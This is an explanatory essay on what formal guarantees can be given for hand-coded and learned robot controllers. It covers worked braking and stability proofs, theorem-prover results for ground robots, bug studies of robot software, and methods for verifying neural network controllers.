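# What hand-coded and learned control can guarantee for autonomous robots

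## What a robot controller is, and what a guarantee about it says

A robot controller is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In a robot vacuum cleaner, it uses signals from the bumper and wheels to set the speed of two motors. In a driverless car, it uses camera images, radar echoes and the current speed to set the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers can write a controller by hand, compute it from a mathematical model of the robot, or train it from data. People disagree about whether that choice changes what can be guaranteed about the robot. Some engineers think guarantees are possible only for hand-written and model-based controllers. Others have proved properties of trained neural networks and think guarantees are possible for learned controllers too. Some think the method alone makes little difference, and others would get the guarantee from a separate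 monitor that checks each action before the robot carries it out.

The dispute matters most for robots that act without supervision. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, define these as systems that "decide for themselves what to do and when to do it". Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that autonomy removes a safeguard, because nobody watches an autonomous machine closely enough to step in when it goes wrong. The right action is also often unclear, because the robot meets situations that nobody listed. Listing more situations helps only to a limited extent. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, warn that developers may end up fitting a car to its test scenarios, so that passing them doesn't show how it will behave in others. A guarantee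 therefore has to describe the situations it covers ("any speed up to 30 m/s, any gap above so many metres") rather than list them one by one.

In mathematical terms a controller is a function π that assigns an action u to each state x. The state is the set of numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as position, speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The robot acts, its surroundings change, and the controller senses the result and acts again. The controller and the physical system together form a closed loop:

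x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

Here f is the environment model, the mathematical description of how the robot and its surroundings move. The variable w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a worn tyre or another driver's decision. The control period is the time between one decision and the next.

### Ways to produce a controller

The most direct way to specify a controller is to write its function down. A rule pairs a condition with an action, such as stopping if an obstacle is closer than two metres. A feedback law is an equation that computes a correction from an error. For example, it can set a car's steering angle in proportion to the car's drift from the middle of its lane. Rules can also be used for planning. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, if a software agent has the goal of eating and has money but no food, it adds the goal of going to the shop.

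Engineers can instead write a model and have the program use it to search for actions. In model predictive control, the program predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, picks the best sequence that respects the constraints, carries out its first action, and repeats the process from the new state, many times a second. The dynamic window algorithm is a simpler, related method that wheeled robots use to avoid obstacles. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes it as discarding every combination of forward and turning speed from which the robot could not stop in time, then picking the most useful of those that remain. Such controllers count as hand-coded because people wrote the model and the objective, even though nobody wrote down the individual actions.

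Dynamic programming does the searching in advance. Designers divide the possible states into cells, and a computer works backwards from good and bad outcomes to find the best action in each cell. The robot then only has to look up its action in a table. These tables can be very large. The one for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, covers half a trillion regions by Platzer's count.

Learned controllers get their behaviour from training, and most are neural networks. In imitation learning, people record demonstrations, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights until its outputs resemble what the demonstrators did. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, observes the outcomes, and raises the probability of the actions that tended to end well. This requires no equations, and a simulator can supply the outcomes. The robot maker Figure AI used reinforcement learning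 to train its humanoid to walk. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company simulated thousands of copies of the robot, each with slightly different physical properties, and exposed them to varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. The simulator produced years of experience in a few hours, and the network then ran on the real robot without further tuning.

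Most real robots mix these methods. Fisher and colleagues describe a common layout for an unmanned aircraft, in which a decision-maker picks the destination, an autopilot flies there, and each layer needs its own kind of analysis. The division of labour between layers also shifts over time. According to Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02*, a single neural network for balance and whole-body movement replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++. This is a rare case of one company's robots doing the same job with first one method and then the other, but it does not show which is more dependable, since The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* found no data on error rates.

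Some controllers combine features of hand-coded and learned control. Researchers train networks to copy an engineered model predictive controller and run in its place. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software, produce another kind of hybrid. In *RHO* (2026), an agent writes a multi-file control program and revises it through repeated trials in the robot's environment. In *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), agents write the code beforehand, and the robot runs it with no AI model online. The result is ordinary code, and *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) cites the advantage that people can inspect and revise its task logic, but an agent rather than a person wrote it and refined it by trial and error.

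Guarantees depend a good deal on whether the controller still changes in service. A frozen controller, which stopped learning before deployment, is one fixed function however many weights it contains, so a proof about it remains valid. If the controller keeps learning, each update makes it a different function, and an old proof covers the new function only if it covered everything the updates could produce. Developers can take a middle course by freezing in stages. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), the agent's tools evolve during development, but each accepted version passes a test and then stays fixed for evaluation.

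### A car and a stationary obstacle

A car drives at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle on a dry road. Its brakes decelerate it at a rate of at least B = 5 m/s², and its engine accelerates it at a rate of at most A = 2 m/s². Its controller makes a decision every T = 0.5 s, and the car must follow that decision until the next one. How large must the gap to the obstacle be for each choice to be safe?

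From speed v, a car that brakes at rate B stops within v²/(2B), here 40 m. If the controller accelerates for one more period, the car covers vT + AT²/2 before the next decision and is then travelling at v + AT, with a longer stop ahead of it. Accelerating is safe only if

gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) = 54.35 m.

| Choice for the next half second | Distance covered meanwhile | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from there | Gap needed |
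|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 9.375 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.625 m | 40 m |
| Coast | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Accelerate | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |

Suppose the gap is 52 m and the controller accelerates. Half a second later the obstacle is still 41.75 m away, but the car now needs 44.1 m to stop. It brakes as hard as the model allows and hits the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s. A specific starting state and sequence of events like this is a counterexample to the claim that the controller is safe.

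Mitsch and colleagues proved that this condition keeps a robot clear of stationary obstacles on both straight and curved paths. They left A, B and T as symbols, so the proof covers every value. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye derived a formula for the safe following distance between two cars, which reduces to the same expression when the front car is stationary. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that they included the acceleration term because a car may do anything during its response time, and full acceleration is the worst case.

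The inequality contains only a speed, two accelerations and a time, so it applies however the controller was made. A hand-written rule that accelerates at 52 m is unsafe, and a neural network that accelerates only when the inequality holds is safe. How the controller was made does affect how someone shows that it respects the limit at every speed and gap. A person can check a one-line rule by reading it, but checking a neural network requires a proof about its output over a whole range of inputs, which is called neural network verification. A designer can also prove the limits once, as a control envelope of permitted actions in each state, and let any controller choose among those actions.

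### The form of a guarantee

The braking example is one case of a general form. Let X₀ be the set of permitted starting states and U the set of unsafe ones. A guarantee then states:

For every starting state in X₀, and every sequence of disturbances the model f allows, the closed loop never enters U.

For the car, a state is its gap and speed. U contains every state with a gap of zero or less, X₀ contains the states with a gap larger than v²/(2B), and f is the equations of motion. Formal verification means checking such a statement by mathematical proof.

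Researchers on engineered and on learned control state guarantees in the same form: if one condition holds at the start, another holds after all possible runs. Platzer uses this form for models of computer-controlled machines in general, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses it to unify its survey of methods for neural networks. But *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines safety for neural network controllers over a fixed number of time steps, so a proof of that kind does not cover later steps.

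One way to prove a guarantee is to compute the reachable set, which is every state the closed loop can reach from X₀. If the car is moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m, and its acceleration can be anything between −5 and +2 m/s², then half a second later the gap is between 49.75 and 50.625 m and the speed is between 17.5 and 21 m/s. The analyst repeats the calculation from that whole region for each later step and checks that no region touches U. Exact regions can seldom be computed, so software uses larger regions that contain them. If the larger regions stay clear of U, the proof is sound. If one touches U, the robot may still be safe, because the overlap may come only from the enlargement. These errors can compound from one step to the next.

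The other way is to find an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. For the car, we can use the states where the gap is larger than the braking distance, v²/(2B). While the car brakes at 5 m/s², the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant. At 20 m/s, coasting for one period reduces the margin by 10 m, and accelerating for one period reduces it by 14.35 m. If the controller coasts or accelerates only when the margin is larger than the reduction, and otherwise brakes, a car that starts inside the set is still inside after one period, and by induction after any number of periods.

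An invariant can also mark the limit of what any controller could achieve. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) concerns the largest set of states from which some choice of actions keeps a system within its constraints for all future time. From any state outside that set, every controller will eventually violate the constraints. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 39 m from the obstacle, with brakes that deliver at most 5 m/s², will crash whether its controller is hand-coded or learned.

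### What has to come from outside the proof

People have to supply four things before a proof can begin, and they have to supply them for hand-coded and learned controllers alike.

A guarantee requires a specification, a precise statement of what the robot must always or never do. "Never collide" is too strict, because another vehicle can ram a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define passive safety, which requires the robot to be at rest in any collision, and a stricter version, which also requires it to leave others enough room to stop. A guarantee also requires a model, which in the car's case includes the assumption that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². That assumption is false on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss the equivalent assumption about the car in front. If that car brakes harder than the model allows, their proof no longer applies, but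 a car that prepares for unlimited braking ahead must treat every moving car as if it stood still. They propose that regulators set such numbers.

The guarantee also depends on starting conditions that the controller does not set. If someone switches a car to automatic control at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, the car starts outside X₀ and the guarantee does not apply. Finally, the robot must match what the proof describes. Its code must compute the same function, finish within the control period and receive accurate measurements. Platzer considers the control side of this largely solved if sensor errors stay within known bounds, and calls justifying those bounds the true remaining challenge.

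### Proofs, statistical bounds and tests

Much of the evidence that developers offer for a robot's safety is not proof. A test runs the robot, or a simulation of it, in selected cases, and a pass gives information about those cases. A single failure is enough to refute a guarantee. Some researchers search for failures systematically, a practice called falsification, but the search can miss failures.

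A statistical bound is stronger than a list of passed tests. An analyst infers from a sample of runs, with a stated confidence, that the probability of failure is below some figure. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) obtains such a bound for a learned controller through conformal prediction, which uses errors on sample cases to compute a bound for new ones. The technique assumes that new cases resemble the sample statistically. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) cautions that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this assumption.

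For the car, tests, statistical bounds and proofs can support very different conclusions. Suppose its controller is a neural network that behaves correctly at 20 m/s except when the gap is between 52.00 and 52.01 m, where it accelerates. A thousand tests at random gaps up to 100 m would miss the fault about nine times in ten. After a thousand clean runs, an analyst could correctly state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, even though the fault remains. An attempt to prove that the network always behaves correctly could not succeed, because the claim is false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show in a short lemma that a system that fails on average once in N hours has at least a 13% chance of running for N hours without a failure. For rare failures, the chance is closer to 37%. N hours without a failure is therefore not enough to reliably distinguish such a system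 from one that never fails.

Some results combine the two. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives conditions under which a network inherits the safety guarantee of the controller it imitates, then gives a probabilistic version under conditions that engineers can realistically meet. "Guaranteed" can mean "in every case the model allows" or "with high probability", so a reader has to check which is meant.

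### Safety and progress

Everything so far concerns safety, the claim that something bad never happens. Users also want progress, meaning that the robot reaches its goal. These two requirements conflict, and Mitsch and colleagues note that either is easy to satisfy alone. For example, a robot can stay safe by never moving, or make excellent progress by driving towards its goal at full speed and ignoring all obstacles.

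Progress is usually the harder of the two to prove, because it depends on what others do. A moving obstacle can block the robot's path, then block the new path after the robot replans, so a proof must assume some limit on how long others can stand in the way. Even on an empty straight road, Mitsch and colleagues require the stopping zone to be longer than VT + V²/(2B), where V is the top speed near the goal. With the car's values for T and B and an approach at 3 m/s, that is 2.4 m. Their theorem then establishes that no run overshoots the zone and that at least one run enters it. It does not establish that every run enters it, because their model always allows the controller to brake, and a car that brakes forever never arrives. Akinwande and colleagues set a stricter standard for neural networks, under which every permitted start must lead to the goal within the time limit. A car that stops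 20 m short of its destination and stays there fails this standard, even though it never hits anything.

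## The case that only engineered control can carry a guarantee

A proof about a controller must start from a description of what the controller does. For a hand-coded controller, that description already exists because people wrote it. This is the main reason some engineers think that only hand-coded control can carry a guarantee.

The rule from the car example permits acceleration only if the gap is larger than the distance given by a formula. A reviewer can match the rule to the requirement behind it (never hit a stationary obstacle) and ask what every other line of the program is for. Aviation software standards require this tracing. Nobody can do the same with a neural network, since no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, therefore advises developers to use symbolic programs, made of explicit statements and rules,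 for high-level decisions and planning. He would confine neural networks to jobs such as recognising objects, where rules work badly, and design the rest of the system so that a network's mistakes can't spread. He claims only that symbolic programs are easier to inspect and verify than neural networks, and he admits that somebody has to write the rules and that some problems are hard to express as rules.

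A second argument, which Goldberg (2025) makes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, is that engineers can test, fix or replace an engineered robot's modules one at a time. He describes the algorithms inside them as based on geometry and physics, fully understood and "often guaranteed to perform reliably".

The third argument is that engineers can choose a controller's structure to make a proof possible. They often pick a simple feedback law over a more sophisticated one because mathematicians worked out long ago how to prove properties of the simple one.

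### A stability proof on paper

The classic tool is the Lyapunov function, a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the system is away from the target. An example is the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. The marble keeps losing energy until it rests at the bottom, and we can conclude this without calculating its path.

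Suppose a cart on a rail has to hold a position. Let p be its distance from the target in metres and v its velocity. The controller sets the acceleration to

u = −2p − 3v,

which pulls the cart back in proportion to its error and slows it in proportion to its speed. The closed loop is then p′ = v and v′ = −2p − 3v, where the prime means rate of change. Try

V = 5p² + 2pv + v² = 4p² + (p + v)².

The second form shows that V is positive unless p and v are both zero. Its rate of change is

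V′ = 10pv + 2v² + 2pv′ + 2vv′ = −4p² − 4v²,

which is negative unless p and v are both zero. The cart therefore settles at the target from any starting position and speed.

The same function also gives a safety result. If the cart starts at rest 1 m from the target, V starts at 5 and can only fall, so the states with V ≤ 5 form an invariant set. Since 4p² is never more than V, the cart never gets further than 1.12 m from the target and can't hit a wall 1.2 m away.

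Finding V is routine for a linear system like this one. Its coefficients come from a small set of linear equations, which have a suitable solution exactly when the system is stable. An engineer who chooses a linear feedback law for a system with a linear model therefore knows in advance that stability can be determined, and how to do it.

The proof assumes that the controller corrects the acceleration continuously. If a computer instead evaluates the equation once a second and holds the acceleration constant in between, a cart that starts at rest 1 m from the target is at 0, 1, −2 and 5 m relative to the target after the first four seconds, and the swings keep growing. The same equation works if the control period is shorter than two thirds of a second. So even when the proof about the equation is correct, a program that uses the equation can send the cart off the end of its rail.

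### A theorem prover and a ground robot

A mobile robot combines step-by-step decisions with continuous motion, and its surroundings are less predictable than a rail. Mitsch and colleagues handled both in KeYmaera, a theorem prover, which is a program that builds a proof from fixed rules of logic with some human guidance. (They used its successor, KeYmaera X, only to derive a runtime monitor from the finished model.)

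They first modeled the robot's options. In each control cycle, the robot may brake, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or choose a new curve and accelerate. It may take the last option only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than the safe distance. The model doesn't specify how the robot chooses among the permitted options or curves, so the proof covers every way of choosing. The model also lets the test apply to any obstacle in any position. After each decision, the robot moves for at most one control period, and the cycle repeats any number of times.

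The proof uses the invariant from the car example, that the distance to every obstacle is larger than the braking distance. Showing that every permitted option preserves it is hard because the robot drives along curves, and the exact equations involve sines and cosines, which make the arithmetic undecidable. Mitsch and colleagues avoid solving these equations by proving that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position, large enough to contain any path it could have driven in the time. This is simpler but can make the robot keep up to 41% more distance than it needs. KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. People supplied the invariants, which were the crucial part, and simplified some of the arithmetic.

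The theorem assumes the limits on braking, acceleration and reaction time from the car example, plus a top speed for any moving obstacles. It also assumes that the robot starts at rest and only drives forwards. The basic version assumes exact measurements, but further proofs allow for bounded errors in position and speed and for brakes that respond more weakly than commanded.

These assumptions affect how useful the robot is. Mitsch and colleagues calculate the permitted speed for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², decides every 0.05 s and has 0.25 m of clearance in a doorway. It may drive at 0.61 m/s if all obstacles are stationary, but only at 0.12 m/s if they can move at up to 1 m/s. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² but decides every 0.1 s may not move at all if obstacles can move at up to 2 m/s.

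The theorem is about a model of the algorithm, so a programmer could still implement the algorithm wrongly. Researchers on an earlier project, which Mitsch and colleagues cite, used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that a C program correctly implements the dynamic window algorithm, but they argued only informally about how the robot would move. Together the two proofs nearly connect the code to the robot's motion. Both were possible because people could state what the algorithm was supposed to do. But, as with the car's inequality, the KeYmaera proof doesn't depend on people having written the part that chooses among the permitted options.

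### Certifying a system that changes

In *The infrastructure of life part 1* (Robohub, 2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield argues that learning makes a system hard to certify, partly because safety assurance assumes the certified system will never change. Aircraft autopilots don't learn, and if one did, its certificate would lapse as soon as its behaviour changed.

This argument works against controllers that keep learning in service, but not against frozen ones, which are as fixed as an autopilot's code. Developers replace frozen networks with retrained ones, but they also update hand-written programs, and both kinds of update call for new evidence. More of the old evidence may survive an update to a hand-written program, because a programmer who edits one function can show exactly what changed, and a proof built from separate parts may need repair in only one of them. Retraining can alter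 every weight at once, so little of the earlier analysis may carry over.

Winfield's second reason does apply to frozen networks. He argues that nobody can examine a trained network's internal structure and find out why it made a particular decision, which he calls the black box problem. This is a serious obstacle to reviewing or repairing a controller, but less clearly to guaranteeing its behaviour, because a guarantee concerns what the closed loop does, not why. Someone might prove that a network never accelerates at short range without being able to explain how it recognises short range. Winfield considers assuring learning systems "hard but not intractable", although he suggests that the black box problem may have no solution for neural networks and that developers could avoid it by using other kinds of AI.

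### The 2025 debate about data

Roboticists argued publicly over engineering and learning in May 2025, when ICRA, a large robotics conference, closed with a debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. *Science Robotics* published a written version that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued for data, and Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park for models. According to the blog post *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, the speakers were assigned their sides, and all six personally favour some mixture of the two.

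In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus argued that physics supplies clean models for controlled environments, but that their assumptions fail elsewhere. She gave folding laundry as a task that no model built from first principles can capture. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. With more training data, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had once programmed by hand. Garg argued that experiment has to come before theory for tasks this complex.

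Billard argued that real-world robot data is scarce while tasks vary without limit, and that data brings understanding only through a model. Kaelbling warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't" and said that safety-critical applications need more than trial-and-error learning. Park was concerned that a method that handles more than 99 percent of cases can still fail catastrophically in the rest, as a self-driving car might.

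Most of this was about which approach will get robots to do more things sooner. Kaelbling and Park came closest to discussing guarantees when they warned about rare failures, but they didn't show that any engineered controller avoids them. When an audience member asked about safety, Goldberg, the moderator, recalled a demonstration in which a robot under purely model-based control shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a razor. Sitting for that took confidence, but one successful shave doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

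Rus's laundry example is awkward for both sides because a guarantee needs an environment model. If nobody can write one for laundry, then neither a learned nor a hand-coded laundry robot can have a guarantee.

Goldberg's editorial is also mainly about capability. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, whereas the largest robot dataset reported so far holds about one year of experience. Simulation can supply the missing data for walking and flying, but it often fails for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. He therefore wants companies to combine engineering with learning, so that robots are reliable enough to sell and can collect data as they work. His examples are the robotaxi company Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a package-sorting company that he co-founded.

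He said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that most roboticists still believe in this kind of engineering. Yet he expects learning without hand-written models to win eventually, which suggests he doesn't think that only engineered control can be trusted. His company's record shows the difference between reliability and a guarantee. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages, but they drop one a few times an hour. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, where people step in to help, but it would not meet a specification that a package must never fall.

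### Bugs in hand-written robot software

The main objection to this view is that developers seldom prove hand-written robot software correct. Winfield conceded in his 2017 essay that engineers used difficult techniques to prove autopilots safe but did not apply them to delivery drones or assistive robots, and he was willing to bet that the same was true of driverless cars. Studies of bug reports describe the faults found in unproved software.

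Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs for sensing, planning and movement exchange messages. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects. It found 364 bugs in how components interacted with each other, with hardware or with their surroundings, and analysed a random sample of 121. Nine of these were faults in collision detection. In one, planning software for robot arms left a shape out of the scene it checked for collisions, so the arm could hit obstacles. Elsewhere, a steering controller treated position commands as velocity commands, and a navigation program applied a setting that the user had switched off and so underestimated the robot's minimum turning radius.

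These findings complicate Goldberg's argument about modules. An engineer can test each module separately and still miss a fault that appears only when two of them exchange data, and about a quarter of the closed bugs were of this general kind. However, developers did find and fix the faults, repairing 73 of the 121 with one of 22 recurring remedies, such as correcting a mismatched name or adding a missing check.

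Driving software has similar problems. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) examined 15,099 merged code changes in two open-source systems and collected 1,331 bug fixes, 338 from Baidu's Apollo and 993 from Autoware. Changes to path planning made up 22.9% of the fix patterns, and changes to the control of steering, brakes and throttle made up only 1.4%. That fits the idea that engineers have mastered low-level feedback better than planning, though planning may just involve more code. The sample includes errors in documentation and build scripts and excludes every repair that touched more than one file.

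Some of the faults in such software cause crashes, at least in simulation. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that generates driving scenarios and searches for ones in which the car misbehaves. The tool found 18 bugs in Autoware, 13 in a simpler driving program called Behavior Agent and three in the simulator. Collisions helped reveal 76% of them. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises earlier work that catalogued 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware and 235 in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. About 26% of the OpenPilot bugs were in planning and control.

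Hand-coded drone autopilots have had many bugs, even though their basic task, keeping an aircraft stable with feedback, should suit engineered control. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) cites a study of 569 bugs in the two leading open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, including misused formulas and limits that wrongly allowed negative values. Automated scans of ArduPilot's code found 889 defects over four years. *Avis* (2021) reviewed 394 bug reports about the same two autopilots from 2016 to 2019 and kept 215 that were relevant and clear enough to classify. The most serious bugs made a drone crash or fly away.

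These numbers are not failure rates, because popular projects attract more bug reports and a long list of closed bugs partly reflects diligent maintenance. The studies also don't compare hand-written controllers with learned ones doing the same job, so they don't show which kind fails more often. Testing also catches many bugs without any proof. Luckcuck cites a study of 33 bugs from one robot's field test, in which the researchers could reproduce all but one in a crude simulation. The studies do show that a controller doesn't carry a guarantee just because people wrote it.

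The obstacle-avoidance theorem assumes that the robot knows where the obstacles are. If a bug removes an obstacle from the robot's map, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that robot. To rule out such cases, someone would have to verify the code and the messages between programs as well as the algorithm.

A weaker version of this view holds. People who write a controller can give it a structure that proof methods can handle, and they can say what each part is meant to do. That makes a proof possible, and often much easier, but a hand-coded controller has no guarantee until someone completes the proof. The stronger claim, that only engineered control can carry a guarantee, depends on whether anyone can produce such proofs for trained networks.

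## The case that learned control can be verified

Once a neural network stops learning, it is a fixed formula. It computes each output by multiplying by fixed weights, adding, and applying a simple function such as relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Nobody can say what a single weight is for, but the formula is complete and exact, so a proof can start from it just as a proof about hand-written software starts from the code. Researchers have proved properties of trained controllers for cars, drones and docking spacecraft this way, at least in mathematical models of those machines. All of these controllers are tiny compared with the networks in the newest robots.

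### Bounding a network's output

A controller can receive infinitely many different inputs, so verification programs work with whole ranges of inputs at once. Take a network with one input, two relu neurons and one output:

y = relu(2x − 3) + relu(2 − x)

Suppose x lies between 1 and 2, y is a speed command in metres per second, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method calculates a lower and an upper bound at each step of the formula. Since x is between 1 and 2, 2x − 3 is between −1 and 1, and its relu is between 0 and 1. 2 − x and its relu are also between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This interval bound is sound, because no output lies outside it, but it doesn't prove the claim, even though the claim is true because y never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because adding the ranges treats both neurons as if they could peak at the same x,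 when the first peaks at x = 2 and the second at x = 1.

One remedy is to split the input range. If x is between 1 and 1.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 1.5 and 2, the first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron with straight lines instead of numbers. Over this range, the first neuron is at most x − 1, and the second is exactly 2 − x. Their sum is at most (x − 1) + (2 − x) = 1, which proves the claim without any splitting. The x cancels because both lines are written in terms of the same input. The first neuron is also at least x − 1.5, so y is at least 0.5. The true range of y is 0.5 to 1, so the bounds are exact in this case.

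In larger networks the lines are loose too, so programs combine them with splitting. They pick a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, compute new bounds for each case, and split again wherever the proof still fails. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so ten can give 1,024 cases and 300 can give more than 10⁹⁰. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that network verification is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

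Many problems can be solved much faster than in the worst case, because good bounds settle most neurons without a split and graphics processors can handle many cases in parallel. α,β-CROWN, the program that won this year's verification competition, works this way. It also adjusts its bounding lines by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, to make the bounds as tight as it can. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 such tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool earned ten points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer, which discouraged guessing. The problems ranged from the small ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical question about a classifier is whether any slight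 change to a particular picture would change its label. Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

### From one output to the closed loop

A bound on one output doesn't yet make a robot safe, because each action changes the next input. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, and x is its distance from the centre line in metres, negative to the left. In each control period it shifts sideways by u, so its next position is x + u. A network with two neurons computes

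u = relu(−x/2) − relu(x/2),

which equals −x/2, so the robot halves its error at every step. It starts within 1 m of the centre line, and the walls are 1.2 m away.

With interval bounds, each neuron outputs between 0 and 0.5, u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and x + u is between −1.5 and 1.5. That range includes both walls, so the proof fails at the first step. If we continue the calculation, the range extends to 2.25 m on each side after two steps and to almost 58 m after ten, when the real robot is within a millimetre of the centre line. The range grows because the calculation allows a robot at x = 1 to move another 0.5 m to the right, although the network would send it left.

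Linear bounds retain most of the connection between x and u. They put u within 0.25 of −x/2, so x + u is within 0.25 of x/2 and must lie between −0.75 and 0.75. This range is 1.5 times as wide as the true one, but it does not reach the walls. It also lies inside the starting range of −1 to 1, so the set calculation has reached a fixed point, and the starting range is an invariant. A calculation over a few steps can therefore give a guarantee with no time limit.

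For a real robot, the program also has to bound the motion between decisions. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) first compute linear bounds on the network's output at each decision. They then hold that output constant and compute the motion in smaller time steps, representing the set of possible states by a simple polynomial plus an interval for the error. Because both steps use the same linear form, the calculation keeps track of how the action depends on the state.

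Some error still builds up. Shen and Chou tested a four-rotor drone whose neural controller had two layers of 64 neurons. Over their standard time horizon, the median ratio of the computed set's volume to that of the set they found by simulating many sample flights was 1.9. Over a horizon five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs in which the bounds grew to infinity. Splitting the range of the drone's starting roll, pitch and yaw into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite bounds to 24%.

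Sasaki and colleagues report on a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop problems like these. The 2026 comparison covered four tools and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons drives a car behind another that suddenly slows down, and the tools have to show that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 decisions. In another, a network with one layer of 500 neurons has to bring a wheeled vehicle to a target within ten seconds. Both allow only a narrow range of starting states. The following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 m/s, and the wheeled vehicle's initial heading varies by about half a degree. A proof for the car therefore doesn't cover a start at 25 m/s. Covering the full range of speeds would require repeating the proof for many small starting sets or finding an invariant.

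The tools are also based on different assumptions. One, immrax, treats every controller as if it acted continuously, although most act once per control period. The difference between continuous and periodic control was enough to destabilise the cart on the rail.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

Using a certificate function avoids the build-up of error because the proof involves checking one condition at every state instead of following the robot from step to step. Finding a Lyapunov function for the cart was routine because its model and controller were both linear. There is no routine method for neural controllers, so researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function.

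In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train the two networks together. The certificate V must be positive and decreasing everywhere except at the target. Training starts from randomly chosen states and penalises the networks wherever either condition fails. A fast search then looks for the worst violations, for example by moving each sample state in the direction that increases the penalty. Any counterexamples it finds go into the training data, and training resumes.

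When the fast search finds nothing more, a slower program called dReal checks the whole region. It divides the region into boxes, computes interval bounds on both conditions in each box, and subdivides any box where the bounds are inconclusive. If it reaches a tiny box that still fails, the learner samples new training states around that box and the cycle repeats. If every box passes, the conditions hold at every state in the checked region, including those that never appeared in training.

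This division of labour answers the common worry that training is unreliable, because only the verifier has to be correct. It also shifts the hard part of the proof from people to an optimiser, which proposes the certificate. In the theorem-prover work on ground robots, people had to supply the invariants.

The check can't show that V is strictly decreasing close to the target, because V and its rate of change are both zero at the target and interval bounds near it always include zero. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target from this check and analyse it with a linear approximation, much as one would analyse the cart. This step needs an upper limit on how sharply the true equations curve away from the approximation. They estimate that limit from dense samples instead of proving it, so this part of the result is statistical. The result is still convincing. In their tightest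 example, the true limit would have to be about one and a half times the estimate before their test failed.

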